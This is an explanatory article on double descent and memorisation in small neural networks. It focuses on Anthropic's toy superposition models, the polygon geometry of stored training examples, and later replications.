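# Memorisation and double descent in small neural networks trained on finite data

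## Overfitting, double descent and the toy model

A model memorises when it stores individual examples from its training data. In double descent, a model's errors on new data fall, climb to a peak and then fall again as the model or its training set grows. Very small neural networks show both. Some have only two internal dimensions, so a researcher can plot everything such a network has stored and compare the plot with the error curve.

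A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm changes these in small steps to lower the loss on a finite set of examples. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over fresh examples from the same source. For networks that sort things into classes, researchers often report the test error instead of the test loss, which is the share of wrong answers on fresh examples. The people who build the network want a low test loss, but the algorithm works only on the training loss, and a low training loss does not guarantee a low test loss.

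### The U-shaped curve

A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training examples and therefore predicts worse on new data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, use the standard illustration, in which polynomials are fitted to points from a cubic curve with a little random noise added to each. A straight line misses many of the points. A cubic predicts very well. Polynomials of higher degree predict worse and worse until the degree is just high enough for the curve to pass through every noisy point, when the predictions are terrible.

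Statisticians explain this with two kinds of error. Bias comes from a model too simple for the pattern in the data, like the straight line. Variance comes from a model so flexible that different training examples would have produced a very different fit. A larger model has less bias and more variance, so the test error should fall and then rise as models grow, tracing a single U. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman therefore warn in their standard textbook that a model with zero training error is "overfit to the training data and will ...".

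Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote that line in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and contrast it with practice. People routinely train large neural networks until the training loss is almost zero, and the networks still predict well, sometimes even when many of the training labels are wrong.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues combined both observations in a single curve, which they named double descent. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can only just fit its training data exactly. Below it, test error follows the classical U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at the threshold. Beyond the threshold, test error falls again, typically to below the minimum of the U.

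One of their demonstrations used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer was fixed at random values, so training adjusted only the second layer's coefficients. With 10,000 of these random features, one per image, the network could only just fit the training set and had no predictive ability. With more features, its accuracy improved dramatically and exceeded the best result achieved with fewer than 10,000. In an ordinary two-layer network, with both layers trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the threshold for fitting the training set was near 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class.

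The polynomials behave in the same way as their degree increases further. At degree 1,000, far more than the data require, the curve found by gradient descent still passes through every noisy point but tracks the true cubic closely. Double descent can also occur without noise. *Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026) samples the smooth function tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100. The error first falls, then grows as huge oscillations appear near both ends of the interval. It falls again past degree 50, the degree at which a polynomial has as many coefficients as there are points.

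The second descent depends on which of the many exact fits the training algorithm finds. A reader of the blog post by Nakkiran and colleagues pointed out that the good fit at degree 1,000 depended on how the basic polynomials were scaled, and that a different, equally natural scaling made the high-degree curve overfit badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed, and added that this curve still overfits more mildly than one near the threshold. It is fairly smooth with narrow spikes at the data points, whereas the curve near the threshold is wrong everywhere.

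Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, traced the effect back to 1989, though Belkin and colleagues had thought that earlier researchers might have overlooked it. That year, Vallet and colleagues demonstrated it on artificial data by varying the number of examples given to a linear classifier. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings that the error falls as soon as one moves away from the point where the numbers of examples and parameters are equal, and in 2000 Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of 2018. Loog and colleagues credit the later work with going well beyond these linear methods, to neural networks and to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

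Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, the paper behind the blog post, then found the curve in modern deep networks, along three axes:

- **Model size.** With the data fixed, larger networks do better, then worse, then better.
- **Training time.** With a large network and the data fixed, test error can fall, rise and fall again as training goes on.
- **Dataset size.** With the network fixed, there can be a range in which additional examples make the test error worse.

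They tied the three together using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure reaches a training error of about zero. Widening a network or training it for longer raises this number. They hypothesised that any change that raises it should lower test error when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set. When the number is close to that size, the same change may lower or raise test error. They acknowledged that the hypothesis was informal, because they chose the cut-off for "about zero" by rule of thumb and had no formula for the width of the range in which a change could do either.

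Their translation experiment shows how more training data can make a network perform worse. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English, using networks of many sizes and either 4,000 or 18,000 training samples. As expected, test loss was lower with 18,000 samples at most sizes. But the peak in test loss also moved to a larger network size, because a network must be larger to fit 18,000 samples than to fit 4,000. For some mid-sized networks, this shift outweighed the general improvement, so 4.5 times as much data gave a higher test loss.

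Two conditions limit how often the effect appears in practice. The first is label noise, or wrong training labels. In a main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced 15% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random wrong ones. They then trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at different widths for 4,000 passes through the data. The test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit the training set. With clean labels the peak on CIFAR-10 shrank to a plateau, though a similar collection with 100 classes gave a peak without any added noise. They regard noise as a stand-in for data that are hard for the model to fit. The second condition is that training runs to the end. If training stops when the test error is lowest, double descent mostly disappears, and they saw no case in which more data hurt with this early stopping.

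The peak is easy to reproduce. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, obtained it again with five-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, but they describe its cause as still not well understood in full generality. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Without any check on overfitting, the second descent in test loss levelled off above the earlier minimum, because the largest models were moving towards reproducing their training images. Stopping the training early removed both the peak and the plateau, and the best results then came from large models.

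### Features and superposition

An error curve measures the size of a network's mistakes, but not what its weights contain. Studying the weights requires a network small enough to examine in detail. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic built one to learn how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that recurs across examples, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text. Elhage and colleagues think of each feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so a network can hold more than m features only if some of their directions overlap. Overlap can cause mix-ups between features, which Elhage and colleagues call interference,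 but these are only occasional if the features seldom occur together. Most features are sparse enough for this to work, since few photographs contain a floppy ear and few sentences mention any given person. Representing more features than the space has dimensions in this way is called superposition.

Nobody has a full list of the features in real photographs or texts, so they made the data up. Each example is a list x of n numbers, and each number xᵢ is one feature. With probability S, the sparsity, xᵢ is zero, which means that the feature is absent. Otherwise xᵢ is a random value between 0 and 1. The network, which they call the ReLU output model, has to squeeze the n numbers through a narrower middle layer and rebuild them on the other side:

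h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. Multiplying x by W gives the hidden vector h, a list of m numbers. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and multiplying h by it gives n numbers again. The bias b adds a constant to each output. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The result x′ is the network's reconstruction of x, and training adjusts W and b to make the squared differences between x and x′ as small as possible.

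With five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on the sparsity S. When every feature was always present, the network placed the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon.

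A short calculation shows why a pentagon can have a slightly lower error than two opposite pairs. Suppose that all five arrows have length 1, b is zero, and only one feature is present, with value 1. That feature's output is then 1, which is correct. Before ReLU, each other output equals the cosine of the angle between the two arrows: about 0.31 for the two neighbours, at 72 degrees, and about −0.81 for the two arrows on the far side, at 144 degrees. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the neighbours contribute to the squared error, which is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Adding this up over the five features gives about 0.95. Two opposite pairs make no error on four of the features but miss the fifth entirely, for a total of 1. A slightly negative bias lowers the pentagon's error further by reducing the neighbours' outputs, but it makes the model less accurate when a feature is only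 weakly present.

Without ReLU, the negative values would count too, and the pentagon's total would rise to 7.5. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping the other three gives a total of just 3, so a purely linear network never uses superposition. Sparsity matters because these totals are calculated with one feature present at a time. When two far-apart features occur together, each lowers the other's output, and ReLU cannot correct that.

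Elhage and colleagues also measured how much room each feature gets. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the arrow Wᵢ, Ŵᵢ is the same arrow rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The top of the fraction is large if the network represents the feature at all; the bottom counts how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one the network has dropped scores 0. In the regular pentagon the bottom comes to 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues warned that such neat geometry may be partly a quirk of the toy model.

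### From unlimited data to a finite training set

The 2022 study assumed an unlimited supply of examples, so storing any single example would not help a network, and overfitting could not arise. Real language models learn from finite collections of text, and they can reproduce some passages word for word.

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), another Anthropic study, began with the question of how a network could memorise text. A network could act as a lookup table, with one neuron, or internal unit, for each memorised text, which becomes active when that text appears and triggers the right continuation. This would be extremely wasteful, because each neuron would be used for only one passage. But since an input matches only one memorised passage at a time, the detectors for different passages should not be active together. Superposition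 causes interference between things that occur together, so storing these detectors in superposition would cause almost no interference. A network might therefore pack memorised examples into overlapping directions just as it packs sparse features.

To test the idea they kept the ReLU output model and trained it on a fixed set of T examples. They used n = 10,000 features with a sparsity of S = 0.999, so that an example contains about ten features on average, and in the main experiments only m = 2 hidden dimensions. They also rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorisation easier. The loss is

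L = (1/T) Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The inner sum adds up the squared error over the features of one example, the outer sum runs over the training examples, and dividing by T gives the average. Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, is 1 throughout. The test loss is the same average over new examples from the same random source. The correct output is always the input itself, so the data contain no wrong labels, yet the test loss peaked at intermediate values of T. When T was small, the columns of W were scattered irregularly, with no pentagon, but the hidden vectors of the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon.

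## How a small network stores individual training examples

Henighan and colleagues were looking for this polygon. One of them, Chris Olah, had predicted it would appear in roughly this set-up, and Tom Henighan carefully tuned the training until it did. They chose the data to produce the most extreme version of the effect, so they had a specific reason for most of their settings.

### The set-up

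The high sparsity (S = 0.999) makes it unlikely that two examples share a feature. Because there are many features (n = 10,000), each example still usually combines several. If each example had only one feature, storing examples would be the same as learning features.

Rescaling every example to length 1 removes differences in size. Before rescaling, the squared length averages about 3.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The lengths would be more even without rescaling if each example contained far more features, but with features this rare, that would require what Henighan and colleagues call "annoyingly large vectors".

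Two hidden dimensions (m = 2) are easy to plot but make training harder. Each network received 50,000 updates from AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and steadily shrinks the weights towards zero (weight decay). Every update used all T training examples (the full batch). Most neural networks train on small random batches, but most such batches would lack a feature that occurs in one example in a thousand, which would make the steps noisy. The step size rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then fell gradually to zero. Henighan and colleagues thought that the number of updates, the full batches and the falling step size all mattered. In some experiments they also trained several networks from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions were much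 less sensitive to these details.

They set the weight decay to a low value, 0.01. Earlier research had found that double descent is strongest when weight decay is low. Storing many examples in two dimensions also takes large weights, which strong decay would shrink.

### Orderly examples, disordered features

The hidden vector of the jth training example, Xⱼ, is hⱼ = WXⱼ. The hidden vectors of the T training examples all had the same length and pointed in evenly spaced directions, so they formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the feature arrows in W showed no order. Each corner is a data-point feature, a direction that stands for only one training example.

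The network computes output i as ReLU(Wᵢ · h + bᵢ). The points h where Wᵢ · h + bᵢ equals zero form a straight line in the plane. The output is zero on one side of this line, and on the other side it is positive and grows with distance from the line. To rebuild an example without also producing its features for other inputs, the network needs a line that separates this example's hidden vector from all the others. Placing the hidden vectors at the corners of a regular polygon makes this possible, because a straight line can cut off any single corner, however many there are.

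### How large the weights must be

The exact solution is simple if no two examples share a feature. The examples are then perpendicular to each other. Perpendicular examples also share no features here, because the features are never negative and a sum of non-negative products is zero only if every product is zero.

Let X be the table whose columns are the T training examples, and let U be a table with two rows whose columns u₁, …, u_T are evenly spaced arrows of length 1. Now set

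W = λUXᵀ

where λ is a number that scales all the weights. Each example has length 1 and is perpendicular to the rest, so XᵀXⱼ is a list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The hidden vector of example j is therefore hⱼ = λuⱼ, a corner of a regular polygon whose corners lie at distance λ from the centre.

Next, take a feature i that occurs in example k with the value Xₖᵢ, and set its bias to −cXₖᵢ. When the input is example j, the network's output for this feature is

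ReLU((λ² cos θⱼₖ − c) Xₖᵢ)

where θⱼₖ is the angle between corners j and k. If the input is example k itself, the angle is zero and the output should equal Xₖᵢ, so λ² − c = 1. For any other input the feature is absent and the output should be zero, so the bracket must not be positive. The neighbouring corners, at an angle of 2π/T, are the hardest to silence. They require λ² cos(2π/T) ≤ c. Putting the two conditions together gives

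λ² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

Features that occur in no training example need only a column of zeros and a bias of zero or less.

With five examples, the smallest λ² is 1.45 and c is 0.45. The pentagon with arrows of length 1 and no bias leaked 0.31 into each neighbouring output. With slightly longer arrows and a matching negative bias, the leak disappears completely and the reconstruction is exact. The price rises steeply with T:

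| Training examples (T) | Angle between neighbours | Smallest λ² | Length of hidden vectors (λ) | Bias strength (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 36° | 5.24 | 2.29 | 4.24 |
| 30 | 12° | 45.8 | 6.76 | 44.8 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 507 | 22.5 | 506 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 50,661 | 225 | 50,660 |

For large T, λ² is close to T²/(2π²). The biases therefore grow roughly as T², while the entries of W and the lengths of the hidden vectors grow in proportion to T.

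Henighan and colleagues state that the network can memorise any number of perpendicular examples of length 1, given unlimited numerical precision. The precision matters because each output is a small difference between two large numbers. With 1,000 examples, the network multiplies a value by 50,661 and subtracts 50,660 times the same value. Weight decay also discourages such solutions because it penalises the sum of the squared entries of W. For T examples, this sum is λ²T, which is about 1,370 for 30 examples and 50,700 for 100. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at around T = 30.

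Extra hidden dimensions let the network store many examples with a much smaller λ. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, use a classical result about points on a sphere: in d dimensions, up to 2d directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, but with more than that some pair must be closer. The toy network can therefore store 2m examples in m hidden dimensions with λ = 1 and no bias. Storing more requires biases, but the corners have more room to spread out than they do in two dimensions. On a sphere in three dimensions, the spacing between T points shrinks only as 1/√T, so λ² grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T².

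### Why the spacing is even

The gaps around a circle add up to 360 degrees, so the smallest gap among T points can't exceed 360/T degrees. If all the hidden vectors have the same length, the closest pair determines how large λ must be, so the required λ is smallest when the vectors are evenly spaced.

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) finds the same shape in classification networks with many more classes than internal dimensions, where each class has its own direction. The networks were trained with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a network gives the correct class a low probability, and all the vectors were kept at length 1. In the limit of a setting that sharpens the probabilities, the best arrangement puts each point as far as possible from the convex hull of the others, the smallest shape without dents that contains them.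 In two dimensions, this arrangement is a regular polygon. With T corners, the distance from one corner to the hull of the rest is 1 − cos(2π/T), the same quantity that sets the smallest λ² above, so a shallower corner is harder to separate from the others with either loss.

### Why examples fit where features do not

The same network represents only about five sparse features in two dimensions, yet it can store thirty examples. One reason is that a training example always has the same magnitude, while a feature's value can vary. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for inputs containing exactly one feature with a value between 0 and 1, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where the loss has zero slope and training can settle or stall.

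The pentagon of Chen and colleagues has arrows of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282, whereas storing five inputs of fixed value 1 exactly takes 1.203 and −0.447. With their settings, the network outputs 1.09 for a feature with value 1 and 0.14 for each neighbour, and it outputs zero for a feature weaker than about 0.21. A more negative bias would remove the false output at the neighbours but erase more of the weak features. Chen and colleagues conjecture that, for more than eight features, a polygon with a corner for every feature is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four. This restriction does not apply to inputs of fixed size, because the network can match each bias exactly to the value it has to correct.

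Another reason is that the network never receives two training examples at once, although it often receives two features at once. A different toy model shows the effect of this. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a network without a ReLU to pass 100 features through two dimensions, and scored it only on one target feature per example. Nearly every example also contained some of the other features at low strength. All 100 features received a direction, and when the researchers presented each feature alone, its own output was the highest in 31 cases. Making the other features rarer raised this number above 50. Roe and Goldstein would expect no limit on the number if features never occurred together, much as with memorised examples. Critics replied that ignoring the outputs for absent features makes the task unrealistically easy. The loss of Henighan and colleagues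 counts all 10,000 outputs, so their network has to suppress interference with the ReLU and the biases.

### When examples share features

Randomly drawn examples are not all perpendicular. Two examples share n(1 − S)² = 0.01 features on average, so about one pair in a hundred overlaps. Five examples form only 10 pairs, and probably none of them overlaps. Thirty examples form 435 pairs, of which about four overlap, and a hundred form 4,950, of which about fifty do. Even if the examples are picked by hand, only about 1,000 of them, with ten features each, fit into 10,000 features without overlap.

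When training examples share features, their hidden vectors shift. For example, if two examples each contain ten equally strong features and have one in common, W = λUXᵀ maps the first example to λ(u₁ + 0.1u₂) instead of λu₁. The extra term can rotate the hidden vector by almost 6 degrees, about half the angle between neighbouring corners when T = 30.

An overlap also limits the order of examples around the polygon. The output for a shared feature must be positive at two corners and zero at all the others, and a straight line can cut off exactly two corners only if they are neighbours. Examples that share a feature must therefore be next to each other. With four overlapping pairs among thirty examples, a suitable order usually exists. Among a hundred examples, about eight overlap with three or more others. A corner has only two neighbours, so no polygon can then rebuild every example exactly,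 even with unlimited precision.

Overlapping examples cause difficulty partly because the network uses one weight matrix twice, as W to compress the input and as Wᵀ to rebuild it. Elhage and colleagues tied the weights this way to make clear which direction represents a feature. One matrix works well for both steps when the examples are perpendicular and of equal length. When examples overlap, however, a change to W that moves a hidden vector back to its corner also changes what the network rebuilds from that vector.

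Henighan and colleagues point out that separate tables would have made the rescaling to length 1 unnecessary, and they consider separate tables closer to most real networks. But the hidden vectors would then generally differ in length and not form perfect polygons. Separate tables would also let the network place overlapping examples exactly at the corners, as long as no example is a weighted sum of others. The restriction on neighbours would remain, because each output would still depend on a single straight line.

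### Failed runs with two circles

Occasionally the hidden vectors did not form a single circle, even with few training examples. Olah and Henighan believe that in these runs the points settled on two circles of different sizes and training failed to merge them. These solutions need a large angular gap wherever a point on the smaller circle sits next to one on the larger.

Suppose the circles have radii of 7 and 9. Under the conditions above, neighbours must be at least 12 degrees apart on the inner circle and about 9 degrees apart on the outer circle, but an inner point and an outer point must be at least 40 degrees apart. This is because the line that cuts off the inner point is at right angles to its arrow, and a longer arrow crosses that line unless it points in a clearly different direction.

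Thirty perpendicular examples still fit with ten on the inner circle and twenty on the outer, and the network reconstructs all of them exactly. The squares of its weights sum to 2,110, compared with about 1,370 for the regular polygon. Both arrangements give zero training loss, so only weight decay favours the polygon. Elhage and colleagues found a similar problem with features, where gradient descent had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another and often stopped at one that was not the best.

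### Reading the stored examples from the weights

The exact solution helps explain the scatter of feature arrows in W. If feature i occurs only in example k, its column is λXₖᵢuₖ, which points towards corner k and has a length proportional to the feature's value. The ten or so features of one example therefore lie along a single line from the centre, at random distances. Sorting the arrows by direction could recover the stored examples from W, but with a hundred examples the lines are only 3.6 degrees apart, and a feature that two examples share points somewhere between their lines.

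A network with at least one hidden unit per training example can store the examples much more plainly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied a two-layer ReLU network that removes noise from images. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images point in sufficiently different directions, the training loss has a local minimum at which each image is stored as a scaled copy in its own column of weights and the remaining columns are zero. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights. After training on 10,000 photographs, the columns captured general statistics of the images instead.

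Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, explored the cases in between. In a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, he reported replicating most of their findings with a tenth as many features. He also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), here meaning networks with two separate tables of weights and a ReLU between them. Their inputs were one-hot, with one feature set to 1 and the others to 0.

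Hobbhahn could read a dictionary from the weights of the simplest of these networks. Each input activates a pattern of hidden units, and that pattern selects the output. The first set of biases makes the hidden values slightly positive so that the ReLU does not set them to zero. He could still read the dictionary in a network trained with cross-entropy that had 20 inputs and ten hidden units.

The ReLU on the hidden units also changes the polygon, because hidden values can no longer be negative and all the points have to lie in one quarter of the plane. When Hobbhahn gave such a network sparse inputs with many features, the biases shifted the circle towards that quarter, and the points formed horseshoes around the switch from memorising to generalising. With a squared-error loss, these networks also reconstructed one-hot inputs poorly when they had far fewer hidden units than training examples,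 a problem that did not occur in networks without the hidden ReLU.

Hobbhahn found stranger shapes when he removed the ReLU and trained with cross-entropy, so that the network only had to identify the strongest feature of its input. With 500 examples, 1,000 features and about ten features per example, the network identified the right feature for every training example but no test example, so it had evidently memorised the training examples. The columns of its first table filled a square, the hidden vectors formed a rose with petals, and the columns of the second table formed a circle.

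Hobbhahn could explain the second half of the process. The network scores each possible answer by multiplying the hidden vector by that answer's column in the second table and adding a bias. In effect, the hidden vector rotates and stretches the circle of columns. In the examples he checked, the correct answer scored highest once the biases were added, although some of the biases lowered its score.

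Hobbhahn was less sure why the square appeared. A hidden vector is the sum of the columns for an example's ten or so features, weighted by their values. He compared this to a weighted vote among the corners of the square, and guessed that a square makes the votes easier to balance, but had no mathematical argument for it. He ruled out some simpler explanations. The square also appeared when he drew the starting weights from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, and when he used the full input as the target instead of its strongest feature. Separate tables alone were not the cause, because they still gave circles with the original loss.

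The square is consistent with the polygon result for cross-entropy, which holds for vectors of fixed length. Hobbhahn's hidden vectors could vary in length, and Jiang and colleagues found that networks with many classes do not produce vectors of equal length and spacing when only weight decay limits the vectors' size.

Hobbhahn regarded the square as a special case and did not expect to see it in real models. He found that even small increases in complexity made the stored dictionary much harder to read. He had no reliable method for converting it back into an understandable form, and he suspected that some parts of memorisation would always be messy.

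## What changes as the training set grows

A polygon with five corners is easy to recognise in a plot, but a plot is much less help with 700 corners or more than three hidden dimensions. Henighan and colleagues therefore needed to measure how much room each example took up as the training set grew from a handful of examples to many thousands.

### The dimensionality of an example

They took the formula for the dimensionality of a feature and put the hidden vectors of the training examples in place of the feature arrows. The dimensionality of example i is

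D = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ = WXᵢ is the example's hidden vector, ĥᵢ is the same vector rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all T training examples, including i itself. As with features, a score of 1 means that the example has a hidden dimension to itself.

For a regular polygon with T corners at distance λ from the centre, the numerator is λ². Each term in the denominator is λ² times the squared cosine of the angle between two corners. These squared cosines average one half when the polygon has three or more corners, so the denominator is λ²T/2 and the dimensionality is 2/T, regardless of the polygon's size. Each example therefore has a dimensionality of 0.4 when there are five examples and 0.02 when there are a hundred. In a network with m hidden dimensions, evenly spread examples each have a dimensionality of m/T.

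The formula for features does not change. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it as "feature capacity" and writes it as ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)². Dividing the numerator and denominator by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives the version of Elhage and colleagues.

The dimensionalities of all the examples add up to at most m, and so do those of all the features. When m = 2, T examples arranged in a polygon reach this limit, because each has a dimensionality of 2/T. The features reach it too, but the total is divided among many of them. In the exact solution for perpendicular examples, a feature with value x in a stored example has a dimensionality of x² × 2/T. With a hundred training examples, about 950 features share the total of 2, an average of roughly 0.002 each. In a network that has learned features, a few of them account for most of the same total. The largest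 feature dimensionality is therefore a much better guide to what a network has learned than the average over all features, which is about the same in both cases.

### Three regimes

In the small networks with m = 2, the dimensionalities of the examples followed 2/T up to several hundred training examples, while those of the features stayed low. These networks stored the examples as polygons.

With about 5,000 or more training examples, five features had much larger dimensionalities than all the other features and the examples. Their arrows formed a pentagon, the same shape Elhage and colleagues found with unlimited data, and the network largely ignored the remaining 9,995 features. All 10,000 features are equally important and equally common in the long run, so these five stand out by chance.

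The five pentagon arrows each scored noticeably less than the 2/5 of a perfect pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the other 9,995 arrows, each of which adds a very small amount to the denominator of the score. If these were only a hundredth as long as the pentagon arrows and pointed in random directions, they would together add about 0.5 to the 2.5 that the pentagon contributes, and each of the five would score 0.33 instead of 0.4.

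The hidden vectors of the training examples also formed a pentagon in this regime, though for a different reason than at T = 5. With features this rare, about 99.5% of examples contain none of the five and lie near the centre. About one in 200 contains exactly one, which puts it on that feature's arrow. About one in 100,000 contains two or more, and these appear as outliers between the arrows.

Between several hundred and about 5,000 training examples, neither shape appears. Henighan and colleagues describe the networks in this range as messier and harder to interpret. Each example and each feature has only a small fraction of a dimension to itself.

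### Weights and biases

The lengths of the hidden vectors and feature arrows also changed greatly with T. They peaked at around 30 examples, fell rapidly in the middle regime and levelled off once the networks had learned features. The overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and that of the biases followed the same trend.

The exact solution explains the rise. It requires weights of overall size λ√T and biases of overall size c√T, where λ is the distance of the corners from the centre and c = λ² − 1 is the bias strength. Both grow with T, but the biases grow faster and overtake the weights at seven examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, found that the biases began smaller than the weights, overtook them as the training set grew, and became smaller again in the regime with five features.

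In the exact solution, λ keeps growing as examples are added, so there is no peak at T = 30. The observed peak is probably due partly to the length of training. AdamW changes each weight or bias by at most roughly the current step size per update, which limits the total change over all 50,000 updates to about 25. For a feature with a value of 0.32, which is typical in a ten-feature example, storing thirty perpendicular examples exactly takes a bias of about −14, which is within that limit, but storing a hundred takes about −160. Overlaps between examples, which become common at about the same point, also rule out an exact solution.

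The fall in weight size with large training sets is easier to explain, since a pentagon of features does not need large weights. With the arrow length of 1.170 that Chen and colleagues calculated, the squared lengths of the five arrows sum to about 7, compared with about 1,370 for thirty stored examples.

### How large the bump in test loss is

Some random training sets are easier to memorise than others, for instance because few of their examples overlap. Henighan and colleagues therefore trained networks on four different training sets of each size and averaged their test losses, so that the result would not depend on a single draw. The average loss had a clear bump at the transition between storing examples and storing features.

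The bump is small in absolute terms. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a test loss of exactly 1. At the top of the bump, the test loss was about 1.01, which is about 1% worse.

Test loss starts close to 1 because very small training sets contain few of the features. Five examples, for instance, contain only about 50 of the 10,000. About 95% of new examples contain none of those 50, so the network has learned nothing about their features and outputs values close to zero.

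The improvement after the bump is smaller still. Each feature accounts for, on average, one ten-thousandth of an example's squared length, so five features account for 0.05%. Even if the network reconstructed all five perfectly and produced no false outputs, the test loss would fall only from 1 to 0.9995.

A network could reduce its loss by more than that without using its input. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), a theoretical study of the same toy model, shows that the best constant output for a feature that the network does not represent is the feature's average value, which is slightly above zero. For the data of Henighan and colleagues, setting the biases to output these averages would lower the loss by roughly 0.07%. So the two-dimensional network does learn generalising features, as the geometry clearly shows, but it hardly gets better at its task.

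The theory of Guo and colleagues shows how much wider the network would have to be. They assume unlimited data in which every feature is equally common, and ask how many features a trained network represents. Below a critical width, some features get an arrow of appreciable length while the rest get almost none, even though nothing in the data distinguishes them. Above it, every feature gets an arrow. The critical width grows in proportion to

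E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of features present in an example. The constant in front is of order one and depends on how much the values of the features vary. With n = 10,000 and E = 10, the expression comes to about 69. A network with two hidden dimensions is therefore far below the critical width, where the features it leaves out account for nearly all of the loss. Networks with 70 or more dimensions would have much more to gain from the switch to features.

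### Varying the width, weight decay and training time

The bump in networks with only two hidden dimensions could have come from their extreme narrowness or from failures in training. Henighan and colleagues therefore varied the number of hidden dimensions m together with T, training four networks for each combination and averaging their losses. Wider networks, which train more reliably, showed the bump too. Adding training examples made the test loss worse for some combinations of m and T, and adding hidden dimensions did so for some as well. Nakkiran and colleagues had found the same two effects in networks for images and translation.

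They then used networks with m = 4 to test two other settings:

- **Weight decay.** Lowering it made the bump larger. Raising it from 0.01 to 1.0 removed the bump altogether.
- **Training time.** More passes through the training set made the bump larger.

Both results agree with earlier work on double descent. They are also consistent with the polygons requiring large weights and biases, which take many updates to build up. AdamW's weight decay limits each weight to about 1 divided by the weight decay, because at that size the shrinking cancels out the largest step the algorithm would normally take. A weight decay of 0.01 permits values up to about 100, but a weight decay of 1.0 holds every weight and bias to about 1. In two dimensions, storing even ten perpendicular examples exactly takes typical biases of −1.3. Four dimensions leave more space between the hidden vectors, so the network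 can store more examples before it reaches the limit, but not hundreds.

### Replications

Henighan and colleagues published Jermyn's replication with their paper, as they did Hobbhahn's. With two hidden dimensions, Jermyn found the same three regimes, with hidden vectors and feature arrows that looked much like the originals. The numbers were another matter:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
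|---|---|---|
| Middle regime begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| Network learns features | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |
| Overall size of the weights between T = 100 and T = 1,000 | roughly level | rising |
| Peak size of the biases | | about three times the original |

The largest gap is in the test loss. The correct output always has length 1, so a loss of 5,000 means the network's error was typically about 70 times as long as the correct output. Jermyn suspected that the differences in the test loss and in the limits of the middle regime had the same cause. That seems plausible, because larger weights and biases can turn a slightly misplaced hidden vector into a very large error.

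Jermyn repeated the runs several times, got the same result, and found no departure from the published description. Henighan and colleagues replied that some setting must differ between the two set-ups, but they did not know which. They were not very concerned, because they cared about whether the transition exists and not about where it falls in a toy problem. That position is reasonable for the geometry, but the test loss is 1% above that of a network that outputs zeros in one set-up and 500,000% above it in the other, so the height of the bump should not be generalised beyond the toy model.

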